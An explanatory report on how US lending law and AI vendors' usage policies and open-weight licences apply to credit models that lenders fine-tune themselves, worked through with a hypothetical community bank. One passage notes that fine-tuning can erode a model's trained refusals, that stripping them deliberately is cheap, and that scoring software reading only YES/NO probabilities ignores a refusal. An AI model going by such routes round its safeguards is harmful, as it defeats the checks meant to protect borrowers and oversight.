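# Does existing lending regulation constrain AI credit models that lenders train or fine-tune themselves?

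## What are self-trained and fine-tuned credit models, and which lending rules could apply to them?

A credit model estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Lenders have used statistics for this since at least 1941, when David Durand applied them to instalment loans. Most models still compare a new applicant with past borrowers whose loans have already ended in repayment or default. Lenders use the estimate, either automatically or as an aid to staff, to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. In the United States, three federal statutes govern these decisions, all passed between 1968 and 1974, before almost all the software that lenders now use was written.

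A lender can rent access to a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) from an AI company, which sets limits through its terms and monitoring. Alternatively, the lender can build a self-trained model from scratch on its own or purchased data. It can also download an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that determine its output) anyone may copy, and continue the training on its own past loans to produce a fine-tuned model. The company that published the parameters does not see what the lender does with them. The lender must still follow sector rules, which are the laws, regulations and supervisory practices that bind a firm because it lends money, whatever technology it uses.

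Lenders have long trained their own credit models by fitting statistical formulas to their own loan books. They were already doing this in 1995, with no AI vendor overseeing them. Now a fairly small bank can do the same with a language model.

### From application to decision

The model uses the application form (income, job, amount requested) and usually a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments. From these it estimates the applicant's probability of default, *p*.

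The lender then needs a cut-off. Suppose a repaid loan earns it $900 after costs and a defaulted loan loses it $6,000. The expected profit on an applicant with default probability *p* is 900 × (1 − *p*) − 6,000 × *p*, which reaches zero at *p* = 900/6,900, or about 13%. The lender expects to lose money on applicants above that cut-off and refuses them. It can also charge a higher interest rate. If that raises the profit on a repaid loan to $1,500, the cut-off rises to 20%, and some applicants whom the lender would have refused get an expensive loan instead.

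With most credit models, the model outputs a number and people at the lender decide what to do with it.

### Four models a lender can run itself

The scorecard is the oldest of the four. Its builder sorts each input into bins and gives each bin a "weight of evidence", which is the natural logarithm of the share of repaying borrowers in the bin divided by the share of defaulters in it. If 10% of repaying borrowers but 30% of defaulters had card balances above 75% of their limits, that bin gets ln(0.10/0.30), or about −1.1. Logistic regression then finds the weights *b* in the formula ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …, and the lender rescales the result into points. Anyone can see how many points an applicant lost for each fact. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) dates the scorecard's dominance to the 1990s and states that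 nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending.

Gradient-boosted trees are the main alternative to scorecards. A decision tree splits borrowers by yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have been in their job for less than a year. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors of the earlier trees, and adds up their outputs. The sum can capture combinations that a basic scorecard misses, for example that a short time in a job matters only when card balances are high. Unlike a scorecard, the resulting model has no single list of points. XGBoost, a program for building such trees, is widely used in industry, according to *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026).

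More complex models can be only slightly more accurate than logistic regression. Researchers usually measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), standard logistic regression scored 0.8902 and XGBoost 0.8940. A logistic regression that used customers' daily records as whole curves scored 0.8996, which was not statistically different from XGBoost. With only month-end figures, that model scored 0.8920, so the daily data improved accuracy more than switching to XGBoost did.

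A fine-tuned language model takes in the applicant's file as text and returns a default probability. The most detailed industrial example is *LendNova* (Shamsi, Novokmet and colleagues, 2026), from the Canadian financial company Wealthsimple, which used the bureau records of about a million Canadians. The team translated the bureau's codes into plain English "credit stories" and fine-tuned FinBERT, a small language model pretrained on financial text. The bureau's own credit score had an AUC of about 0.8 on the same data, and the best LendNova model's AUC was 3.63% lower. The approach's appeal was lower cost, because a lender that works from raw records need not buy the bureau's ready-made summary features, but Wealthsimple kept its savings figures confidential.

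*V4FinBench* (2026), which covers company bankruptcies rather than consumer loans, reports a less favorable result for a fine-tuned language model. It compares Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with XGBoost. At the first forecast horizon, the language model reached an AUC of 0.825 and XGBoost 0.995, and XGBoost stayed ahead at every other horizon. Limited computing power restricted the language model to a subset of 20,000 cases, but XGBoost was trained on the same subset.

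The last of the four is a language-model agent, which reviews the file and makes the decision itself. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination, the instruction tells the model to act as an automated underwriting assistant, approve or refuse a loan, and assign a price tier from 1 (cheapest) to 5. In one variant, the agent may first request another record, such as a reference check. The agent doesn't have to give a probability, so the lender may have no number on which to set a cut-off.

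Open-weight models do poorly at judging loan applications without further training. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States. None beat a plain logistic regression when the applications were in a standard data format, though a few did slightly better than it when the same facts were worded differently. The data sets were small, with between 614 and 1,451 applications each. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a GPT model came close to conventional machine learning on loans from the online lender LendingClub. But the fullest prompt also included a conventional model's prediction, so this is weak evidence for the language model on its own.

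### How fine-tuning works

A hypothetical bank has $4 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, would generally call it a community bank, a term that the OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective Fall 2025* (2025) uses for banks with less than $10 billion in assets. The bank has records of 60,000 past personal loans, 4,800 (8%) of which defaulted. It downloads an open-weight language model and fine-tunes it on those records.

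The bank first labels each loan, which requires a definition of default. Shamsi and colleagues counted a card account as bad if, within 18 months, the borrower fell 90 days behind or the lender wrote the debt off. A different window would change the labels and therefore the model. The labelled records cover only people the bank approved, because nobody knows whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

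Next the bank turns each file into text, such as "Card balances are 45% of limits; no late payments; six years in current job", followed by a question about default and the correct answer, YES or NO. It sets some loans aside for testing. Shamsi and colleagues trained on 60% of their sample, and part of the rest came from a later period, which shows how well a model performs when conditions change.

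A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the bank can divide the probability of YES by the combined probability of YES and NO and treat the result as *p*, the predicted chance of default. During training, the software gives each loan a penalty of −ln(*p*) if the borrower defaulted and −ln(1 − *p*) if not. A model that gives every applicant an 8% chance of default gets a penalty of about 2.53 for each defaulter and 0.08 for each repayer. The software works out which small change to the parameters would lower the penalty, makes it, and moves on to the next batch of loans.

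A model that answered NO every time would be right for 92% of the loans but useless to the bank. Shamsi and colleagues therefore gave defaults more weight in the penalty. This helps the model find defaulters but also raises its probabilities, so a bank that copies the method has to rescale them before comparing them with a cut-off.

The other problem is that an open-weight model has billions of parameters. The usual shortcut, LoRA, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small correction to them. *LIFT* (2025), which applies LoRA to the risks of truck driving, writes this as *W* = *W*₀ + α*BA*, where *W*₀ is a block of original parameters, *W* is the corrected block, α scales the correction, and *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, matrices of width 16 have about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

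Fine-tuning a credit model is within a small bank's reach. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) ran three open-weight models of seven to nine billion parameters, without fine-tuning them, on four graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Fine-tuning can also improve small models considerably. In *BoostLLM* (2026), a fine-tuned open model with four billion parameters was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate on general table data than a method built on OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

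An applicant asks the hypothetical bank for a personal loan. Her card balances are at 82% of their limits, she has three late payments on record, and she has been in her current job for five months. The bank's software writes these facts into the same template, and the model returns only a probability. Because it is above the cut-off, the bank refuses her.

### How far lenders use each kind

The bank in the example is ahead of common practice. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the broadest survey, covers 352 financial firms that responded between October 2025 and January 2026. About 54% were at least piloting AI for credit risk and underwriting. Across all their activities, 75% used classical machine learning, 71% generative AI (models that produce text or other content) and 52% agents. These three figures include uses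 such as coding and customer service, so they do not show which kind of model assesses borrowers. The respondents volunteered, and only 16% operated in North America.

The same survey gives only indirect evidence about the use of open-weight models. It found that 63% of firms build on external foundation models (large general-purpose models), 20% use Meta's models and 15% use those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both companies have published open-weight models, but the survey does not separate firms that run a copy themselves from firms that rent access.

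Supervisors at the European Central Bank, which oversees the euro area's largest banks, reported in November 2025 that no bank had told them of using generative AI for credit scoring. The banks cited development time, cost and trustworthiness, and relied on established machine learning. In the United States, the OCC noted a month later that some banks were deploying sophisticated models to improve underwriting, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). By May 2026, banks were using generative AI and agents mostly for productivity and customer service, and the OCC expected that they might extend them to "material financial decisions", according to *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's summary of the regulator's next report.

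Agents have so far mostly taken over work around the loan decision:

- First Internet Bank, in Indiana, cut compliance reviews of government-backed small-business loans from between eight and ten hours to under one, as reported in PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026).
- TD's agent gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications, as Crosman (2026), in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, reported.
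- At Austria's Erste Bank, Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built a prototype that checks corporate loan files against lending policy. It caught 11 of 13 known exceptions and raised some false alarms, and it runs on a model that a vendor hosts.

Business lending may be moving faster. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. Zest AI's *Financial Institutions Race to Adopt Generative AI in Lending* reports that 67% of 106 US lenders surveyed in August 2025 had a generative AI strategy or would have one by 2026, but Zest AI sells lending software.

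Scorecards and boosted trees still account for most automated credit decisions. Lending rules are harder to apply to a fine-tuned language model, so it is worth working through how they apply to one.

### The legal map

Four bodies of US federal rules could apply to such a model. The table abbreviates the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

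| Rules | What they cover | Whom they bind | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA (1974) and Regulation B | Discrimination in credit of any kind; notice and reasons after a refusal | Creditors: those who regularly take part in credit decisions, banks or not | CFPB, bank regulators, Federal Trade Commission, Justice Department; applicants can sue |
| FCRA (1970) | Accuracy and use of credit reports; notice when a report contributes to a refusal | Credit bureaus, firms that send them data, firms that use their reports | CFPB, bank regulators, Federal Trade Commission, state officials; consumers can sue over many of its duties |
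| Fair Housing Act (1968) | Discrimination in housing, including home loans and loans to repair or improve a home | Housing lenders, banks or not | Department of Housing and Urban Development, Justice Department; applicants can sue |
| Bank supervision | Safe and sound operation, which includes the models a bank relies on | Banks and credit unions | OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve or National Credit Union Administration, depending on the charter |

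In the example, ECOA applies to the bank's refusal. FCRA also applies if the card balances and late payments came from a credit bureau. The Fair Housing Act applies only if the applicant wanted the money for something like a new roof.

### Statute, regulation and guidance

The entries in the table differ in legal force. Only Congress can write or change a statute. An agency writes a regulation under power that a statute gives it, and normally has to publish a proposal and take comments first. A regulation binds lenders much as a statute does, but the agency can rewrite it by the same procedure, and a court can strike it down if it goes beyond the statute.

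Supervisory guidance is a regulator's statement of good practice and lacks the force of law. In 2021 the federal bank regulators committed in their regulations not to bring enforcement cases over a breach of guidance alone. Banks still have reason to follow guidance, because examiners visit, assign ratings and ask for changes, and because a badly tested model can amount to an unsafe practice, which a statute forbids.

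Each of the main duties on a credit model comes from a different one of these layers. ECOA itself requires lenders to give refused applicants reasons. Regulation B contained the "effects test", which treated unjustified harm to a protected group as discrimination even without intent. The Act does not spell out this test. The detailed expectations about testing a model are in guidance.

Guidance is also the easiest of the three to replace. According to American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC updated their framework for banks' models on 17 April 2026, for the first time in 15 years, and left out generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". The $4 billion bank may fall outside the new guidance both because its credit model began as a generative one and because the agencies aimed the guidance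 mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

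## What do model vendors restrict, and what is left when a lender runs the model itself?

If the $4 billion bank had rented a language model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead of fine-tuning its own, it would still owe its applicants everything that sector rules require, and it would also face vendor guardrails. The vendor sets terms of use, trains the model to refuse certain requests, and monitors its service for misuse.

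### What the hosted services require

Anthropic has the most detailed rules on credit. Its *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, treats several lending tasks as "High-risk", including approving or refusing a loan, setting its amount or interest rate, cutting an existing credit line, and producing a credit score for any of these decisions. Before the lender acts on a model's recommendation on any of these tasks, a qualified person with the authority to change it must meaningfully review it. The lender must also tell the applicant clearly that it used AI, though it need not name the vendor or the model.

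Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that wholly favor the person, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for loan approvals. A more important exclusion for lenders is that the requirements do not apply when the model only applies a fixed rule or formula and exercises no judgment about the individual. A bank could apparently have Claude, Anthropic's model, run each application through the bank's own scorecard and send out the result without human review.

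Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses, so a bank could have argued that they did not cover a risk estimate seen only by its own staff. The current policy is broader and covers anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation.

OpenAI requires less. Its *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, prohibit automating "high-stakes actions" without human review in sensitive areas, including "financial activities and credit". The previous version, *Usage policies* (2025), covered only "high-stakes decisions"; the new wording adds transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person. OpenAI does not specify who must do the review or whether that person must be able to overturn the result, and it does not require the lender to tell the applicant about the AI.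 A separate rule against classifying people by their social behavior or personal traits could apply to a lender that scored applicants on their social media posts.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" without human supervision, and gives finance as an example. A refusal could count as detrimental but an approval on ordinary terms probably would not, so a lender could automate approvals and send only refusals to staff. Google does not require lenders to notify applicants.

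Vendors also restrict how a lender may use a hosted model to build its own. Anthropic prohibits customers from training any AI model on Claude's output without its authorization. If the bank had Claude rewrite its 60,000 loan files in plain English and then fine-tuned an open-weight model on the results, it would need Anthropic's permission. OpenAI's rule covers models intended as substitutes for OpenAI's own, and it extends to labels and scores used in training. It is debatable whether a bank's credit model is a substitute for OpenAI's service.

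### Licences for downloaded models

The hosted-service policies do not govern an open-weight model that the bank runs on its own computers. The only vendor terms that apply are in the licence that came with the download, and licences differ between companies and sometimes between versions of the same model.

| Model | Licence | Rule on credit or discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and Llama 4 (Meta) | Meta's own | No discrimination or other unlawful or harmful conduct in providing credit |
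| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 | None |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek's own | No use that has the effect of discriminating against legally protected groups; no fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights |
| DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025 | MIT | None |
| Mistral Small 3 and Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | None, though a short usage policy requires users to obey the law |

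Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard open-source licences that disclaim all warranties. They let anyone use, change and sell the material for any purpose, as long as the user keeps the copyright and licence notices. A lender that downloads Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 therefore accepts no licence condition about how it treats borrowers.

Meta's rule is the only one in the table that mentions credit, but it adds little to the law because ECOA already prohibits discrimination in lending. DeepSeek's first licence for V3 went further than the hosted terms of the three US vendors by covering discriminatory effects as well as intent. DeepSeek dropped those conditions three months later, when it moved V3 to the MIT licence. OpenAI prohibits unreviewed credit decisions on its own servers but attached no such condition to gpt-oss, so a bank can avoid the rule by running gpt-oss itself.

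Some licences also limit use by the size of the user. Meta requires a company with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence, but no community bank will reach that threshold. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, so a bank that already has a copy of a model under that licence can keep using it even if the developer attaches stricter terms to its next model.

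### What survives downloading and fine-tuning

Vendors can monitor how a lender uses a model, or suspend its access, only if its requests pass through their servers. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to detect misuse, according to the support page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, and Anthropic can warn a customer, slow its access or cut it off. When a lender runs Llama or Qwen itself, Meta and Alibaba don't receive its requests and aren't providing a service they could suspend.

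On paper, licence terms still apply after a lender downloads and fine-tunes a model. Meta's licence covers modified versions, so a bank that fine-tunes Llama on its past loans is still bound by the rule against discrimination in credit. But Meta can't see how the bank uses the model, so it would have to learn of a breach some other way.

A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals because they are part of its parameters, but fine-tuning can weaken them even if the lender doesn't intend it. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that the damage is greater when the new examples resemble the developer's safety-training examples. Loan records probably look little like those examples, so fine-tuning on them might leave many refusals intact. Removing refusals deliberately is cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee put the cost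 at a few thousand dollars of computing for a recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu, though its concern was hacking rather than lending.

For a credit model, though, trained refusals hardly matter. Azime and colleagues asked ten open-weight models to judge loan applications, and the models did so. Even a model trained to refuse would produce a score, because the bank's software uses only the probabilities of YES and NO. Suppose the model gave a 90% probability to words that begin a refusal, 2% to YES and 8% to NO. The software would ignore the 90% and calculate a default probability of 0.02/(0.02 + 0.08), or 20%. That is above the bank's 13% cut-off, so the bank would reject the applicant without seeing that the model's most likely response was a refusal.

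### Do the vendors' terms protect borrowers?

Borrowers lose almost no protection against inaccurate output when a lender runs the model itself, because vendors already leave accuracy to the lender. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible" for its use of the output and for checking that the output is accurate. Anthropic likewise holds the lender's human reviewer responsible for accuracy. The usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't require a lender to test the model on past loans before using it on new applicants, and they don't set an acceptable error rate.

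The terms do not require the lender to give a refused applicant reasons either. If the bank in the example had used Claude, the applicant with card balances at 82% of their limits would learn from the notice that AI had played a part in the decision, but not whether the balances, the late payments or her five months in the job had counted against her. With OpenAI or Google, she would not even learn that AI was involved unless some other rule required the bank to tell her.

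Anthropic explicitly prohibits discriminatory practices and predatory lending, while OpenAI and Google rely on general prohibitions of illicit or unlawful activity. None of them requires a lender to compare refusal rates between groups, and human review is a poor substitute for that comparison. If a lender refuses 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 450 of 1,000 Black applicants, a loan officer who reviews the files one at a time could find a plausible reason for every refusal and never notice the gap.

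The main protections a borrower loses are therefore the review requirement and Anthropic's notice. Review has some value, since a loan officer might see, for example, that the three late payments all date from one hospital stay and reverse the decision. But the vendor would struggle to check that the review happens, because the bank's requests look much the same whether staff spend ten minutes on each recommendation or none.

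Vendors' enforcement also does little for the applicant. The usual penalty is loss of access to the service, which does not get her the loan or any compensation, and she has no contract with the vendor to rely on. Lending does not appear to be the vendors' main concern. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic attributed its new examples to misuse it had seen in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. A vendor can also cut off a customer without announcing it, so public reports would be an unreliable guide to how often it acts against lenders.

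Most automated credit decisions never had these protections, because no AI company's usage policy covers a bank's own scorecard or boosted trees. A bank that fine-tunes Qwen has no fewer of these protections than a bank that uses those models, but the fine-tuned model is much harder to understand.

### Chinese models and the House report

Several of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and their origin has drawn more political attention in the United States than the loss of vendor guardrails. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of these models, after an investigation that began in April. The committees found that companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American systems. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use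 of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the investigation focused on three companies that are not lenders, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

A bank might use an arrangement much like Airbnb's. Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen on a service provider's computers in the United States, and one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, and its only connection to the company that trained the model was the licence.

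The committees found that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product without disclosing where it came from. A bank that buys lending software may therefore not know that it contains a Chinese model, although bank supervisors expect a bank to understand the models it buys as well as those it builds. The committees also warn that Chinese models' behavior can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. That is a reason for a bank to test a downloaded model on its own applicants, but it is not evidence that any Chinese model has made unfair credit decisions.

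The report makes 12 recommendations, none of which is law. One would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The US government counts financial services as a critical infrastructure sector, so the ban could reach banks if Congress treated lending as a sensitive function. The committees also want companies to keep an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. This would help a bank that buys software more than one that chose and downloaded its own model.

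The government has gone further with its own computers. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order, dated 24 July, that tells federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them, including other companies' products built with DeepSeek (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). The order does not cover private computers (Udinmwen, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, 2026). One reason for the order was that DeepSeek sends data to servers in China (Johnson, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). A bank that runs the model on its own computers can block such transfers, so that objection applies mainly to DeepSeek's hosted service.

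Banks also have to satisfy their supervisors. On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence*, a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI in ordinary business. The title is the agency's expanded term for AI. If a bank does not understand a model it has downloaded, examiners can ask for changes to the model, whichever country it came from.

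## Do the equal credit and credit reporting laws depend on who built the model?

ECOA covers the $4 billion bank because the bank decides who gets credit. The bank's duties are the same whether it uses a scorecard, a rented model or a fine-tuned copy of Qwen. Many of the FCRA's protections, however, apply to companies that supply information about people to others, so an applicant has fewer protections under that law when the score comes from the lender's own model.

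### Who counts as a creditor

The CFPB's version of Regulation B defines a creditor as anyone who "regularly participates in a credit decision" in the ordinary course of business. The definition depends on what a firm does and exempts no technology. The CFPB's *§ 1002.1 Authority, scope and purpose* applies the regulation to business and personal credit, all types of lenders, and "all methods of credit evaluation". The regulation excludes certain car dealers, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still covers them. The regulation applies to lending within the United States, so a bank in Ohio that fine-tunes a Chinese model has the same duties as one that fine-tunes an American model.

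The regulation divides those methods into "empirically derived" scoring systems and "judgmental systems", which include everything else. An empirically derived system must meet four conditions. Its developer must base it on data comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied reasonably recently, build it to evaluate creditworthiness, and use accepted statistical methods, and the lender must revalidate it periodically. The bank's fine-tuned model could meet these conditions if the bank tested it properly on past loans. An open-weight model that a bank only prompts to assess applicants probably could not, because nobody built it to evaluate creditworthiness. It would then be a judgmental system, as a loan officer's evaluation is.

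Whether a credit scoring system counts as empirically derived or judgmental matters mainly for age. An empirically derived system may use age as a predictor, as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or older. A judgmental system may consider age only to assess a specific element of creditworthiness. A lender may get its scoring system from someone else, but it must validate the system on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. If the system fails, it no longer counts as empirically derived for that lender.

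The ban on discrimination covers all dealings between an applicant and a creditor, including the criteria for judging creditworthiness, according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.4 General rules*. It also applies to models used after the loan is made, such as those that cut credit limits or choose which late borrowers to pursue.

Regulation B can also apply earlier than a lender expects. Suppose a visitor to a bank's website tells a chatbot her income and debts and asks whether she would qualify for a loan. If the chatbot evaluates that information and turns her down, the bank has treated her question as an application and owes her a notice. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, this depends on how the creditor responds, not on what the consumer asked. A chatbot that only described the bank's general lending policies would not trigger the duty.

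### When a technology firm supplies the model

In a common kind of partnership, a technology firm finds the customers and supplies the model, a bank makes the loan, and the firm or an investor buys the loan soon afterwards. The bank is a creditor because it grants the credit. The firm can be one too, because it takes part in the decision if its model approves or refuses people under rules the firm wrote. Even a firm that only buys loans is a creditor if it influences the decision by indicating in advance whether it will buy.

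Meta and Alibaba, which publish model parameters and take no part in anyone's loan decision, are not creditors. The answer is less clear for a vendor that sells a bank a score and lets the bank set the cut-off. The vendor can argue that the bank makes the decision, but that argument is weaker if the bank always adopts the vendor's recommended cut-off. A website that regularly refers borrowers to lenders counts as a creditor only under the rules against discrimination and against discouraging applicants. The statute's definition of a creditor, quoted in a BankersOnline post, also includes anyone who regularly arranges credit.

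The regulation limits a firm's responsibility for another creditor's violations. An investor that buys the partnership's loans is not responsible for the bank's violation unless it knew or had reasonable notice of the practice before it got involved. This gives loan buyers some reason not to look too closely at a model. The limit is less useful to the bank, which makes the decisions itself and is responsible for its own violations.

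### What a lender may ask

The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* allows a creditor to request any information, with some exceptions. A creditor may not ask about race, color, religion, national origin or sex. It generally may not ask about marital status when someone applies alone for an unsecured loan, or about a spouse unless, for example, the spouse will share the debt. It may ask how many dependents an applicant has, but not whether the applicant plans to have children. It may also ask about immigration status.

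For a scorecard, these limits apply mostly to the application form. A language-model agent that talks to applicants can make up its own questions, and those count as the bank's. If the agent asked our applicant whether her husband also had an income, the bank would probably have broken the rule, unless she was relying on that income or another exception applied.

Applicants sometimes volunteer personal details, such as writing in a comments box that they were recently widowed or that their church will vouch for them. The bank may keep this information but may use it to evaluate the applicant only where Regulation B permits. A scorecard has no column for such details, so they don't affect the score. A language model takes in whatever text the bank gives it, so the bank needs to remove them first.

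The same limits make it harder for the bank to check its model for discrimination. Mortgage lenders must ask applicants about race, ethnicity and sex, but the bank's 60,000 personal loan records probably contain none of this. The bank may collect this information for a self-test, a study of its own compliance, if it tells applicants why it is asking and that they need not answer.

### Which records the bank must keep

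The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires a creditor to keep the application, the notice of its decision and its statement of reasons for 25 months after it notifies the applicant. It must also keep "any other written or recorded information used in evaluating the application". The period is 12 months for business credit and can be as short as 60 days if the business has revenue above $1 million. A lender that knows it is under investigation, or that an applicant has sued, must keep the records until the case ends.

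Suppose the model gave our applicant a 21% probability of default. The bank must keep the short text its software made from her form and credit report, because it used that text to evaluate her. The 21% also looks like recorded information that the bank must keep. But under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, a creditor that decides mechanically, using only the items it entered into its system, may comply by keeping those items. The bank could therefore argue that it may delete the 21%.

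That works well for a scorecard, because anyone with the inputs and the table of points can recalculate the score. To recalculate the 21%, an examiner would need the exact parameters the bank was using that day. If the bank retrains its model every three months and overwrites the old one, it will have replaced the model eight times before the 25 months are up. The rule does not list the model among the records a lender must keep.

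Keeping every version would take little storage, because the bank needs only one copy of the original parameters plus the LoRA correction for each version. With about 131,000 numbers per block and, say, 64 corrected blocks, a correction has roughly 8.4 million numbers. At two bytes each, that is about 17 megabytes.

A lender that uses a language-model agent has more records to keep. If the agent requests a reference check during its review, its decision no longer depends only on the items the lender entered, so the lender cannot use the shortcut and must keep the reference. Agents often write working notes and rely on them to reach an answer. Those notes arguably count as recorded information used in the evaluation, but the rule does not require a lender to create records, so a lender whose software never saves the notes may have no notes to keep.

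The record rule mainly helps examiners and courts, since it gives the applicant no right to see her file. She has up to five years to sue under ECOA, but by then the bank may have lawfully deleted the records.

### Credit reports as training data

The FCRA, published by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2018), defines a consumer report broadly, as any communication by a consumer reporting agency, such as a credit bureau, that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character or way of life and that someone uses, or expects to use, to decide on credit, insurance or a job. A lender that buys these reports is a "user", and the Act allows it to use them only for the permissible purposes it lists. The definition covers only credit for personal, family or household use, so the FCRA has little bearing on a bank that fine-tunes a model on company accounts alone.

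When our applicant asked for a loan, the bank could buy her credit report because the Fair Credit Reporting Act's list of permitted purposes includes a credit transaction involving the consumer. Training a model is not on that list, and the Act does not clearly settle whether the bank may use the reports of 60,000 past borrowers to help judge other people.

The Act's wording supports two readings. It forbids anyone to "use or obtain" a report unless the report "is obtained" for a listed purpose. Under a literal reading, the bank complies because it bought each report to decide that borrower's application. But the ban covers using a report as well as obtaining it, which suggests that a new use needs its own permissible purpose. The Act also makes bureaus require their customers to certify their purposes and to use the information only for those purposes, which favors the stricter reading.

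The lenient reading is probably the safer assumption, because lenders have built scorecards from old credit reports for decades and a ruling against the bank would threaten that practice too. The bank's contract with the bureau might restrict it more than the law does. A cautious bank could also get written permission from new borrowers, since a consumer's written instructions are a permissible purpose.

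Reports on other people are a clearer problem. The bank might want new credit reports on applicants it refused, to learn whether they repaid loans elsewhere. It has no current transaction with them and no account to review, so it has no obvious permissible purpose. The same applies to buying a million strangers' credit files with names attached.

Lenders can instead buy records without names or account numbers. These are arguably not consumer reports, because they do not describe an identifiable consumer. That argument is weaker if the records are detailed enough for the lender to match them to people it already knows.

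The bank's own records are easier to use because a report that contains only information about "transactions or experiences" between a consumer and the firm making the report is not a consumer report. The permissible-purpose rule therefore doesn't restrict the bank's record that a customer missed four payments on its own loan, and the bank can train on that record or tell another lender about it. The exclusion applies *solely* to this kind of information, so it would not cover the credit report that the bank holds in the same file.

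### When a builder becomes a reporting agency

The Act defines a consumer reporting agency as anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to furnish consumer reports to third parties, whether for fees or dues or as a nonprofit cooperative. The bank regularly evaluates consumers, but it keeps the results to itself, so it is not an agency. Meta and Alibaba are not agencies either, because they never handle information about the bank's applicants.

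The bank could become a consumer reporting agency if it began selling its scores. It may tell another lender about its own experience with a borrower without becoming one, but a score that also uses bureau data is not solely its own experience. The rules are looser for companies in the same group, which may share such information if they first tell the consumer and give her a chance to object.

A bank does not become a consumer reporting agency just by reporting its loan decision to a partner. According to the FDIC's *Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a lender's message to a broker about a loan decision is not a consumer report if the broker gives the applicant the lender's name and address and the lender sends the required notices.

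Small banks might reasonably want to pool their loan data, since 4,800 defaults is not many. Regulation B allows a scoring system to use data from several lenders. Under the FCRA, a joint company that held the banks' records and returned a score on each new applicant would look a lot like a consumer reporting agency, even if it were a nonprofit. A company that sent each bank a trained model to run in-house would have a better defense, because it would not be reporting on any individual.

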